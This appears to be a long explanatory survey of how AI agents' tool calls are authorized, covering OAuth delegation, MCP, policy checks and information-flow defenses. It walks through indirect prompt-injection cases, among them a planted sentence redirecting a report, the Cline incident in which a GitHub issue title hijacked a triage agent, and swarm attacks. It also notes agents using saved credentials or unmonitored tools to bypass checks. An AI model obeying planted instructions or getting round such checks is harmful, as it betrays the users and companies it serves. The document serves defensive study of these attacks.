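A service at the end of a long chain should be able to check how the authority reached it. Within one company, it can rely on the authorization server to have recorded every actor correctly. When a chain passes through three companies, the service has to rely on three such servers, any of which might leave out an agent or add one that was never involved. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path across successive exchanges. It proposes six ways to record the path, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. An April version of the proposal, posted at the IETF (2026), also sets out when a service may treat earlier actors as more than informational.

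The records vary between systems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that grants, access tokens and transaction tokens have no consistent way to describe an actor or indicate what kind of entity it is. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in the client identifier, while token exchange puts it in the actor claim. A service that checks only one of these fields may mistake an agent's request for the user's own. Inconsistent records also make it harder to reconstruct a delegation chain after an incident.

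Protocols offer even less support for agents that work for a group. Suppose an agent in a team's chat channel can read Alice's salary records, and Bob asks it a question. If the agent uses Alice's authority to answer, Bob may learn something he has no right to know. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, so this agent could read only what Alice and Bob are both allowed to read. But a token like the one above has a single subject, and South knows of no popular protocol for agents that several people share.

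A chain of delegation also constrains an agent only if the agent has no other way to get access. If the reviewing agent runs on Alice's laptop, it may find her saved password or an open session and use that to read record 18. The restrictions in the agent's token would not apply to that request. In the requirements, Reece deliberately leaves this problem to whoever builds the agent's environment. Alice's company would therefore need to run the agent where it can't reach her saved passwords or open sessions, and have the record server refuse any agent it recognizes as using a person's credentials.

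## Deciding which tool calls to allow

Someone has to know what a task needs before they can limit an agent's authority to fit it. For the nightly backup, a programmer could read the code and list the folders it would open. Alice's assistant works out its steps as it goes, and may discover that it needs a second set of figures only after reading the first. The assistant cannot finish if its permissions are too narrow, but if the company permits everything it might need, it may have far more access than the task requires, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

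### Two plans for the same report

Zhou and Zhang show that two plans can produce equally good reports but need different permissions. The assistant could process the approved records on the company's own machine, or it could retrieve a larger set of records and have an outside service analyze them.

| | Local processing | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Records it reads | The 40 approved ones | A larger set |
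| Outsiders who receive data | The report's recipient | The report's recipient and the analysis service |
| Extra permission it needs | Running calculations on a company machine | Disclosing records to another company |

If a system grants exactly the permissions that the hosted plan requires, it follows least privilege, but another company still receives records it never needed to see. Comparing the permissions with the plan would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake was choosing that plan.

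Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare plans before they ask for permissions. Let Π(g) be the set of plans that achieve the goal g well enough, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If Alice's grant covers the 40 records, local calculations and one message, only the local plan qualifies. When no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extension to the grant, offer a less ambitious result or ask the user what she wants.

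The formula does not rank the plans that qualify, and some are hard to compare. For example, local processing keeps the records inside the company, but it may give the agent access to a machine that holds other sensitive files. The agent also needs some access before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the work in stages, so that the company first allows limited access, perhaps to the records' headings, and the agent uses what it finds to choose a plan.

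### What MCP checks

If the assistant uses an outside tool, such as the charting service, it will probably connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The current rules date from July 2026. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes that release as turning lessons from earlier security failures into firm requirements. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so the requirements apply only to servers that choose to use it, and only for connections over the web. A tool server that runs as a program on the user's own machine should take its credentials from its local environment.

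A client may know nothing about a tool server except its address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) specifies how it finds out where to get a token:

1. The assistant's client sends the charting server a request without a token. The server refuses it, and may include the address of a document about itself and the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client fetches the document, from a standard location if the server gave no address. It lists at least one authorization server that the charting server accepts.
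3. The client fetches that authorization server's description of itself. If the name in the description differs from the one the client used to look it up, the client must discard the description. This stops an attacker's site from posing as an honest authorization server.
4. Alice logs in and approves the access in her browser. The client's request names the charting server as the place where it will use the token.
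5. The client attaches the token to every request. The charting server must check that the token was meant for it, and refuse any other.

Until June 2025, tool servers were responsible for logins and tokens. Parecki (2025) lists the move to a separate authorization server among that month's main changes.

These rules bind the token to a destination, so the charting server cannot use the assistant's token at the mail server. But MCP sends it as a bearer token, which is not bound to a key, so a thief can still use it at the charting server.

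The charting server may need data from a storage service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the assistant's token, a practice known as *token passthrough*, and requires a separate token for the storage service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The storage service's logs might attribute the request to the wrong caller. If the charting server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can extract data through the server. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token to reach the others.

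Some developers think a complete ban on forwarding tokens is too strict. peteski22 (2025) argues in *MCP's identity crisis* that the ban does not match the risks, and that a server could validate a token before passing it on. One of the project's collaborators had acknowledged that companies would find an extra layer of OAuth hard to build. Validation would deal with tokens meant for somebody else, but it would not help when an attacker controls the charting server, because a token that is valid at both services still gives access to both. Exchanging the token for a new one avoids this shared access, so the ban seems right wherever an authorization server supports the exchange.

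MCP also has a procedure for agents that find they need more access. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that an agent's task may run for a long time and require new privileges as information arrives. If the assistant's token is too narrow for a call, the tool server should reject the call and list the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token that covers the missing scopes and all those it requested before.

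Keeping the old scopes saves Alice from approving them again, but the assistant's access at that server then tends to grow during a task. If it needed permission to write one file in the first minute, it may still have that permission an hour later. A scope such as "files:write" also does not specify which file.

*Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard from 2023, lets a client describe the access it wants in more detail. Instead of a label for sending mail, the assistant could request something like this:

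```
{
  "type": "report_delivery",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "dana@partner.example",
  "maximum_messages": 1
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to Alice and attach them to the token. This works well when the assistant knows the recipient in advance and the mail server understands this type of request. If the assistant learns the details partway through the task, it needs another token or another kind of check.

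### One call, from proposal to decision

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decision to allow a tool call should be made at the moment of the call.

Suppose the company has these rules for Alice's report:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read record | The record number is between 1 and 40 | Allow |
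| Send mail | Dana is the only recipient, and the attachment is the reviewed report | Ask Alice |
| Anything else | | Deny |

The assistant has finished the report. The model proposes a call that sends it to Dana, with a copy to an address from record 14.

1. **Submission.** The harness does not execute the call. It passes the tool's name and arguments to a policy check, together with the identities of the assistant and Alice.
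2. **Interpretation.** The check works out what the arguments refer to. "Dana" might match two contacts, and a file called "report-final" might not be the version that the reviewing agent approved.
3. **Comparison.** The check compares the call with the rules. Dana is not the only recipient, so no rule permits the call.
4. **Decision.** The check denies the call and returns an explanation. The model drops the copy and proposes the message again. Now the decision is "ask", and the harness holds the message until Alice answers. If she agrees, the broker adds the credential and sends it.
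5. **Result.** The mail server's reply goes back to the model. The check can also use a tool's result to change what the agent may do next.

Even good rules can fail if a tool call is misinterpreted. For example, a tool may start forwarding its input to another company without changing its name or arguments, so a rule that used to be safe now permits a disclosure. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of what it may read, send and change, which the check would compare with the rules. Somebody would have to update the description whenever the tool changed, and the check would miss any effect the description left out.

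A company may have dozens of tools and want one set of rules for all of them. *AuthZEN*, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for requests and responses between the harness and the policy check. The harness sends the subject, the action, the resource and any relevant circumstances, and receives a yes or no, with optional details. Babeanu, in a guide to MCP's June 2025 rules, calls this kind of dynamic authorization the missing piece. The company still has to supply its own rules, because AuthZEN standardizes only the format.

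### Rules that an administrator writes

An administrator can write the rules before any task begins. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts such rules on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change them. Users sign each message they send to the agent, and every tool call must cite the latest verified message. The system then applies the permissions of the person who signed it. It checks whether that person's role may use the tool, whether arguments such as the recipient or file path are allowed, and whether the agent has exceeded its call limit.

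The signatures matter when several people can write to one agent, because a stranger may claim to be its owner. Kodathala reconstructed nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers probed live agents for two weeks. The full system blocked the dangerous call in all nine. A version that checked arguments but not signatures blocked four. It missed the other five because an impostor was asking for something the real owner was allowed to do.

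The main experiment ran 15 language models through eight attack scenarios, five times each. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any run. Among the models that completed all eight, the best refused every attack and the worst refused 38%. Price was a poor predictor of refusal, since the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks.

With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was inevitable, because the test's rules barred the caller from the tools the attacks required. The protection did not vary with the model, which is still useful to know. Each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took more than a second to respond.

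A second experiment used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. No attack succeeded against either of the two models tested, even without a defense, so aiAuthZ could not lower the success rate. It did block seven calls prompted by the attacker's text, including payments and password changes.

It also blocked a legitimate payment, because the rules allowed payments only to known payees. Blocking that one payment cut the share of normal tasks that each model completed from 100% to 80%, so the test must have included only about five such tasks, too few to show much about how often this would happen in practice. But any fixed list of payees can cause this failure, because whether an agent should pay a new supplier depends on what the user asked for.

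### Rules derived from the task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. The agent then opens an email containing a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

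The to-do list and the planted instruction both reach the agent as text from a tool, and both call for more permissions. Progent does not rely on the model to tell them apart. It uses a *solver*, a program that answers precise logical questions, to compare the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that only narrows the agent's permissions takes effect at once. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. This is the subset rule that governs delegation, applied to one agent over time. Even if a planted instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, that model cannot add a permission without approval.

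Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish between information that settles a choice and information presented as granting new authority. An agent may use a trusted company directory to determine which Dana should receive the report, because Alice has already approved sending it to her. If a record contains a request to send a copy to someone else, that would be a new disclosure, which the record cannot authorize.

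Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many normal tasks as before. Most attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

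*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections: people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and planted text may cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver answers the second objection only if someone sometimes refuses an expansion. In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects GPT-4o's skill at writing rules more than the solver's guarantee. Without updates, the initial rules had already reduced attack success to 2.5%.

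Those baselines are also old. With no defense, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, another model in the study, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. None of the banking attacks succeeded against Kodathala's two newer models. The checks are still worthwhile, because other 2026 models made dangerous calls in Kodathala's own scenarios. But on AgentDojo, the checks now prevent fewer successful attacks than Progent's headline figures suggest.

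| | Progent | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model, for each task, alongside optional fixed rules | An administrator |
| Where the check runs | In the agent's software or in a proxy | On a separate machine |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 39.9% without, 1.0% with (GPT-4o) | 0% without, 0% with (two newer models, banking only) |
| Normal tasks completed | About the same | Down from 100% to 80% |
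| Source of delay | Extra model calls to write and update rules | At most 0.03 ms per decision |

The tests differ too much to show which system is better, and Kodathala did not compare the two systems directly. The designs can be combined, because Progent already accepts fixed rules that take priority over anything the model writes. A company could forbid its agents to change passwords and still let a model decide which records a particular report needs.

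Progent and aiAuthZ both fail if the agent can act without consulting them. When Kodathala tried two agent products with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on, the model used those tools and never contacted aiAuthZ. Developers can make Progent cover built-in tools by adding it to the agent's own software, but an attacker who takes over that software can then remove the check. It is safer to turn off the duplicate tools, allow network traffic only through the check, and keep all credentials in a broker behind it.

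Neither system can stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If Alice asks her assistant to order a printer, a seller's web page might lead the assistant to choose that seller's model over a better one, and the rules would still allow the purchase.

### Rules that take earlier calls into account

Suppose the company lets the assistant read salary records and send mail to Dana. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but the company may not want the assistant to email Dana after reading the salaries. A check that considers each call separately cannot enforce that restriction.

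Several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep a history to help decide which tool calls to allow. Bounded Agents records what a session has done and how much of its budget remains, and rejects forbidden combinations. VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of interactions between agents. A related approach tracks where each piece of data came from. All of them depend on observing every relevant event, so the history is incomplete if an agent makes a call through an unmonitored tool.

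Agents also make the old problem of repeated requests harder. If a conventional program gets no reply from a server, it can send the same request again with the same identifier, and the server can discard the duplicate. An agent may instead rewrite the message, split it in two or choose another tool. The server then has no matching identifier and may carry out the action twice. The history has to record that the outcome of the original request is unknown, and the agent should find out what happened before trying again.

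| Source of the rules | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Actions that no task should involve | Blocks unusual but legitimate requests |
| Derived from the task | Work that differs each time | Depends on how well a model interprets the task |
| Based on history | Totals, sequences and repeated actions | Misses whatever the monitor does not record |

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems: enforcing rules while an agent runs, and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions.

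### Proving that a request follows the rules

In all of these designs, the company that writes the rules also has to see the request. Suppose the charting service wants evidence that the assistant's plan complies with a policy, but Alice's company does not want to reveal the plan. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a small working example. The agent sends its public identifier, a hash of its plan, a number that it will use only once, and the time. It attaches a proof of three statements:

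- The sender knows the secret behind the agent's identifier.
- The hidden plan matches the hash.
- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy.

The receiving gateway verifies the proof and rejects any one-time number it has seen before. Generating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and verifying it about 309. Both times include starting a program, so a continuously running service would probably be faster. The measured delay might be acceptable once per plan, but it would noticeably slow an agent that makes hundreds of calls if it occurred on each one.

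The policy is part of the mathematical statement being proved, so changing it means rebuilding the proof system. An agent can also prove that it complies with a bad policy. The prototype does not account for circumstances, such as whether a machine is in use, that can change between the check and the action.

The proof's most important limitation is that it covers only the plan the agent submitted. An agent could prove that it plans to chart 40 approved records, but then send 5,000. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem that needs separate evidence of what the agent ran. Inside one company, the policy check can inspect each call directly, which is simpler and more informative than a proof.

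### Asking a person

Alice may know things that nobody put in the rules, such as that Dana left the partner company last week. In Progent's tests, human review of the initial rules and every expansion reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, compared with 1.0% when the system approved everything. The difference was small because the automatic rules had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Shi and colleagues recommend human review mainly for security-critical work.

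The result also assumes that the reviewer pays attention. NIST's warning about too many approvals gives reason to doubt that, as does some evidence from phones. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents could correctly answer three questions about what permissions meant.

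Users might consider an agent's requests more carefully than an app's, because the requests concern a task they have just assigned. But they might also pay less attention, since an app requests permission once and an agent might do so forty times in an afternoon. After that many requests, Alice may be clicking "allow" from habit, so a log entry showing that she approved a payment is poor evidence that she considered it.

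One response is to ask the user for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes expanded what the agent was allowed to do, so a person would not have had to review the other 94%. Similarly, under MCP's guidance, a tool server that refuses a call for lack of access should list all the scopes the call needs at once, because listing them one at a time would make the user approve several requests for a single action.

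Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related calls into one request. Alice could approve a plan to read records 1–40, have the reviewing agent check the draft, and send the result to Dana. The assistant would then interrupt her only if it needed something outside the plan or could not tell whether the plan covered an action. The request should state what further access it would allow and whether there is a less intrusive way.

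Approving a plan gives Alice a better view of the whole job than forty separate requests would. It also gives her more to read at once, and she has to judge steps before the assistant knows all the details. The plan should therefore leave a few consequential steps for her to approve later, such as sending the finished report, which nobody can undo.

The policy check still has to compare every call with the plan Alice approved, because the assistant may not follow it. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties each approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description. If the assistant changes the recipient after Alice has clicked "send", the custodian has no matching approval and does not send the report.

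## When an authorized agent follows the wrong instructions

SUDP catches a changed recipient because Alice approved one exact message. Many agents have much broader permissions, such as sending mail to anyone. Their requests can pass every check while serving someone other than the user. Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models existed.

### The compiler and the billing file

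In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

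The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. This made the compiler a *confused deputy*. Nobody at Tymshare used a false identity, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler, which had authority from two sources, the user and its own license for SYSX. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

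The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of two "hats" to wear for each request, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

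### A sentence in record 14

Suppose someone outside Alice's company wrote part of record 14 and included a sentence asking for the finished report to be sent to a different address. The assistant's token lets it send mail to anyone. The model reads the record for its figures, follows the sentence as if Alice had written it, and proposes a message to the new address. The broker attaches valid credentials, and the mail server delivers the report.

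This is indirect *prompt injection*, in which the instruction arrives through data the agent reads. NIST also calls it agent hijacking. It differs from a *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to get around a model's safeguards.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant send this request? | Yes |
| Is the assistant working for Alice? | Yes |
| Does its token allow it to send mail? | Yes |
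| Did the instruction come from someone entitled to redirect the report? | No, but nothing checks this |

Surapani and colleagues describe the missing check using two graphs. The first records who passed authority to whom, which a system needs to determine what authority the assistant has. The second records where each piece of content came from, which the system needs to determine whether the text behind a request may invoke that authority. Credentials and delegation tokens supply only the first graph.

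Stronger authentication would make the first two answers in the table more certain, but they were already correct. Signing Alice's messages, as aiAuthZ does, would not be enough either, because the request would cite a message that Alice really sent. If the author of record 14 had signed it, the company would know who wrote the sentence. It would still need a rule about what that person may ask for, and a way to apply the rule to a model that receives Alice's request and the record in one long text.

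### The Cline incident

In February 2026, an attacker used this weakness against Cline, a popular AI programming tool. Its developers used another AI agent to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that on February 9 the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed that outsiders could use this agent to tamper with Cline's releases. According to a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan had confirmed the prompt injection on a copy of the project.

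Eight days later, someone exploited the same flaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the security blog grith.ai's account that the attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report and the sorting agent carried it out. This gave the attacker a token for publishing Cline on npm, where developers download software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that an unauthorized party used a compromised publishing token to release a new version, which stayed up for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machine of anyone who updated. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and that the release contained no malicious code. But the release was downloaded about 4,000 times, by developers who had not agreed to install an agent with full access to their systems.

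The sorting agent's job was to read bug reports, and writing one required no special access, so the attacker could give the agent an instruction without impersonating anyone. A publishing token bound to a key could have helped later in the attack, because a thief could not have used the token without the key. The injection was only one part of the attack, as Snyk also lists weaknesses in how the project handled credentials and stored files between builds.

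Attackers now also send such instructions by ordinary email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### How often models follow planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and an instruction planted in a marketing message tells it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%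 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

A success rate per attempt can also make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can send many emails. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

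Newer models resist the older attacks much better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks saved from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 attempts between them to make a model call a tool unrelated to its task. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking confirmation is meant to make the model record a made-up blood pressure in a health app.

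The target action was usually harmless, so a model could not avoid it just by refusing dangerous actions. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, succeeded within 150 attempts in 13% of scenarios and within the full budget in 34%. Attacks on three Chinese models succeeded almost every time.

| Source | Model | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Human attackers, one turn | 0.5% of attempts |
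| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human attackers, one turn | 8.5% of attempts |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | AI attackers, up to 320 attempts, external defenses off | 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 90% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | AI attackers, up to 320 attempts | 99% of scenarios |

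Kurakin and colleagues did not test models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they turned off the defenses that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so the complete products may do better. Their most useful finding is that resistance depended on which model ran the attack. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the attack, its resistance fell to 87%. A low measured attack success rate may therefore rise as better attackers become available, even if the target model stays the same.

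Resistance does not improve steadily from one model to the next either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small, older GPT-5-Nano did so in only 8.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed them in 8.4% of runs, but it completed only 52.6% of its normal tasks under attack, down from 75.0%, so planted text can disrupt an agent's work even when the agent does not follow it.

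### Making each request carry its own authority

Hardy's solution was to have programs use capabilities, or tickets, instead of file names. Tymshare's compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, so typing the file's name would have no effect.

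If the assistant's only capability for sending mail allows one message to Dana, it cannot send the report to the address in record 14, even if the planted sentence has completely misled the model.

This protection is strong and does not depend on which model the company uses. It becomes weaker when the assistant holds several capabilities that could serve the same purpose. Suppose Alice has also asked the assistant to answer a message from Bob, so it has a capability to write to him. An instruction to send the report to Bob could now succeed, because the model only has to choose the wrong capability.

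In Hardy's compiler, the programmers would decide in advance which capability to use for statistics and which for debugging output, and a user could not swap them with unexpected input. An agent's model, by contrast, makes that choice while it runs, after reading text that may mislead it. The company can reduce the risk by starting a fresh agent for each task, with no capabilities from other work. The company can also let ordinary code make the choice, for example by giving the assistant a "deliver report" tool that always uses Dana's capability.

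Capabilities do not control the content of a permitted message, so a planted sentence could still lead the assistant to put confidential figures in the report to Dana. They also offer less protection for open-ended tasks. If Alice asks the assistant to reply to everyone who wrote to her this week, it has to take the recipients from emails that might contain planted instructions.

### Labeling data and following it

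*Information-flow control* restricts what may happen to data after an agent has read it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. *Confidentiality* labels record how sensitive data is, which determines who may receive it. *Integrity* labels record how much a system may trust data, which determines what actions the data may influence.

For Alice's report, a system could use them as follows:

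1. **Label each value at its source.** Alice's message is trusted. Records are untrusted, because outsiders may have written parts of them. Record 12 may go to Alice, the reviewing agent and Dana. Record 14 contains a customer's home address, so it may go only to Alice and the reviewing agent.
2. **Combine labels when values are combined.** A draft based on both records gets the stricter label of each kind. Its permitted readers are those that both records allow, and its trust level is that of the less trusted record.
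3. **Keep untrusted data from choosing actions.** Text from a record may supply a figure for the report, but it may not determine whether to send a message or to whom.
4. **Check the labels before data leaves.** The system compares the recipient with the permitted readers, and refuses to send the draft if the recipient is not among them.

If R(x) is the set of principals who may receive x, the second step gives

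R(draft) = R(record 12) ∩ R(record 14)

which contains Alice and the reviewing agent, but not Dana. The system would therefore refuse to send Dana the draft. This is right if the draft includes the customer's address, but the same thing happens if the only thing the assistant took from record 14 was a sales total. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this *label creep*. Restrictions accumulate as data moves through a system, until the system blocks harmless work.

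Language models make the third step difficult. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace which variables affect a result. A model reads its whole context at once, so a cautious system has to assume that every part of the context influenced every part of the output. Once the assistant has read one untrusted record, the system would have to treat all of the assistant's later decisions as untrusted.

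### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, avoids this problem by using two models. One plans the work without reading any untrusted data. The other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. For Alice's request, the planning model might write this program:

```
records = read_records(1, 40)
report = summarize(records)
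send_mail(to="dana@partner.example", attachment=report)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the records to the other model, and the sentence planted in record 14 can influence the summary that model returns. But the planted sentence cannot add a fourth line or change the address in the third, because the planning model wrote all three lines before the record was opened.

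The interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", although, unlike Hardy's tickets, they are attached to data. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. This matters most when a plan takes an address from a record, because the tags show that the address is untrusted and the interpreter can refuse to send confidential data to it.

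CaMeL does not protect the content of the summary. A planted sentence could still make the second model leave out a bad result or give a false total, and Dana would receive a misleading summary at the correct address.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. With either system, every model resisted all 105 injection attacks, even when the researchers turned off the policies. This result is therefore no evidence that the policies work. It is also weak evidence for the two-model design, since recent models tend to resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks without any help.

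The utility results are more informative. ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL with the policies off, and roughly twice as many with them on. Unless ELBA completed more tasks with its policies on than off, CaMeL's policies must have prevented it from completing a large share of the tasks it could otherwise do.

CaMeL's protection also depends on the quality of its policies, and *SPA* points out that somebody has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models mathematically how labels move through an agent's conversations and code, and uses the model to identify holes in CaMeL's defenses. The paper also tests its own agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and reports that some kinds of task required relaxing the rules, though its system makes each exception explicit.

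### Getting more work done under the same rules

Systems from 2026 are mostly designed to recover this lost utility. CaMeL gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted text, which is stricter than necessary. ELBA lets that model call tools and uses the labels to block calls that would be unsafe after it has read untrusted text. For example, the assistant could look up an unfamiliar term from a record without being able to mail the record to a stranger.

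After a refusal, earlier systems typically stop the task, whereas *APPA* (2026) looks for another permitted way to continue. It can carry on the work in an isolated branch so that untrusted data does not affect the rest of the task. In its tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results apply only to the policies and attacks tested.

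*Sightline* (2026) reduces label creep by estimating which inputs contributed to a tool call and keeping only their labels. If the report used nothing from record 14, that record's restrictions would no longer apply to the report. On AgentDojo, Sightline removed more unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and its integrity policy let no attack through. However, if a wrong estimate removes a label that is needed, confidential data could leak.

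A company can also limit label creep by how it arranges its agents. Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents, without running any language models. Passing everything through a central coordinator spread sensitive labels further than letting agents exchange data directly, because the coordinator picked up the labels of whatever it relayed. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents did too, but in densely connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

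### Who may make an exception

*Declassification* removes a confidentiality label so that data can go to someone new. Alice's company might declassify the sales total from record 14 so that Dana can receive it. *Endorsement* lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The company might endorse an address from a record after an employee has checked it. Both allow a flow of data that the labels would otherwise block, so a system has to establish who is entitled to make these exceptions.

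Being reliable does not entitle a source to make exceptions. Zhou and Zhang tie trust to the particular decisions that a source may influence. In Alice's case, the roles might be:

| Source | What it may inform | What it may authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Record 14 | The figures in the report | Nothing |
| Company directory | Which address belongs to Dana | Nothing |
| Reviewing agent | Whether the figures are correct | Release of the draft, if Alice's grant gives it that role |
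| Alice | What the report should contain | Anything within her own authority and company policy |

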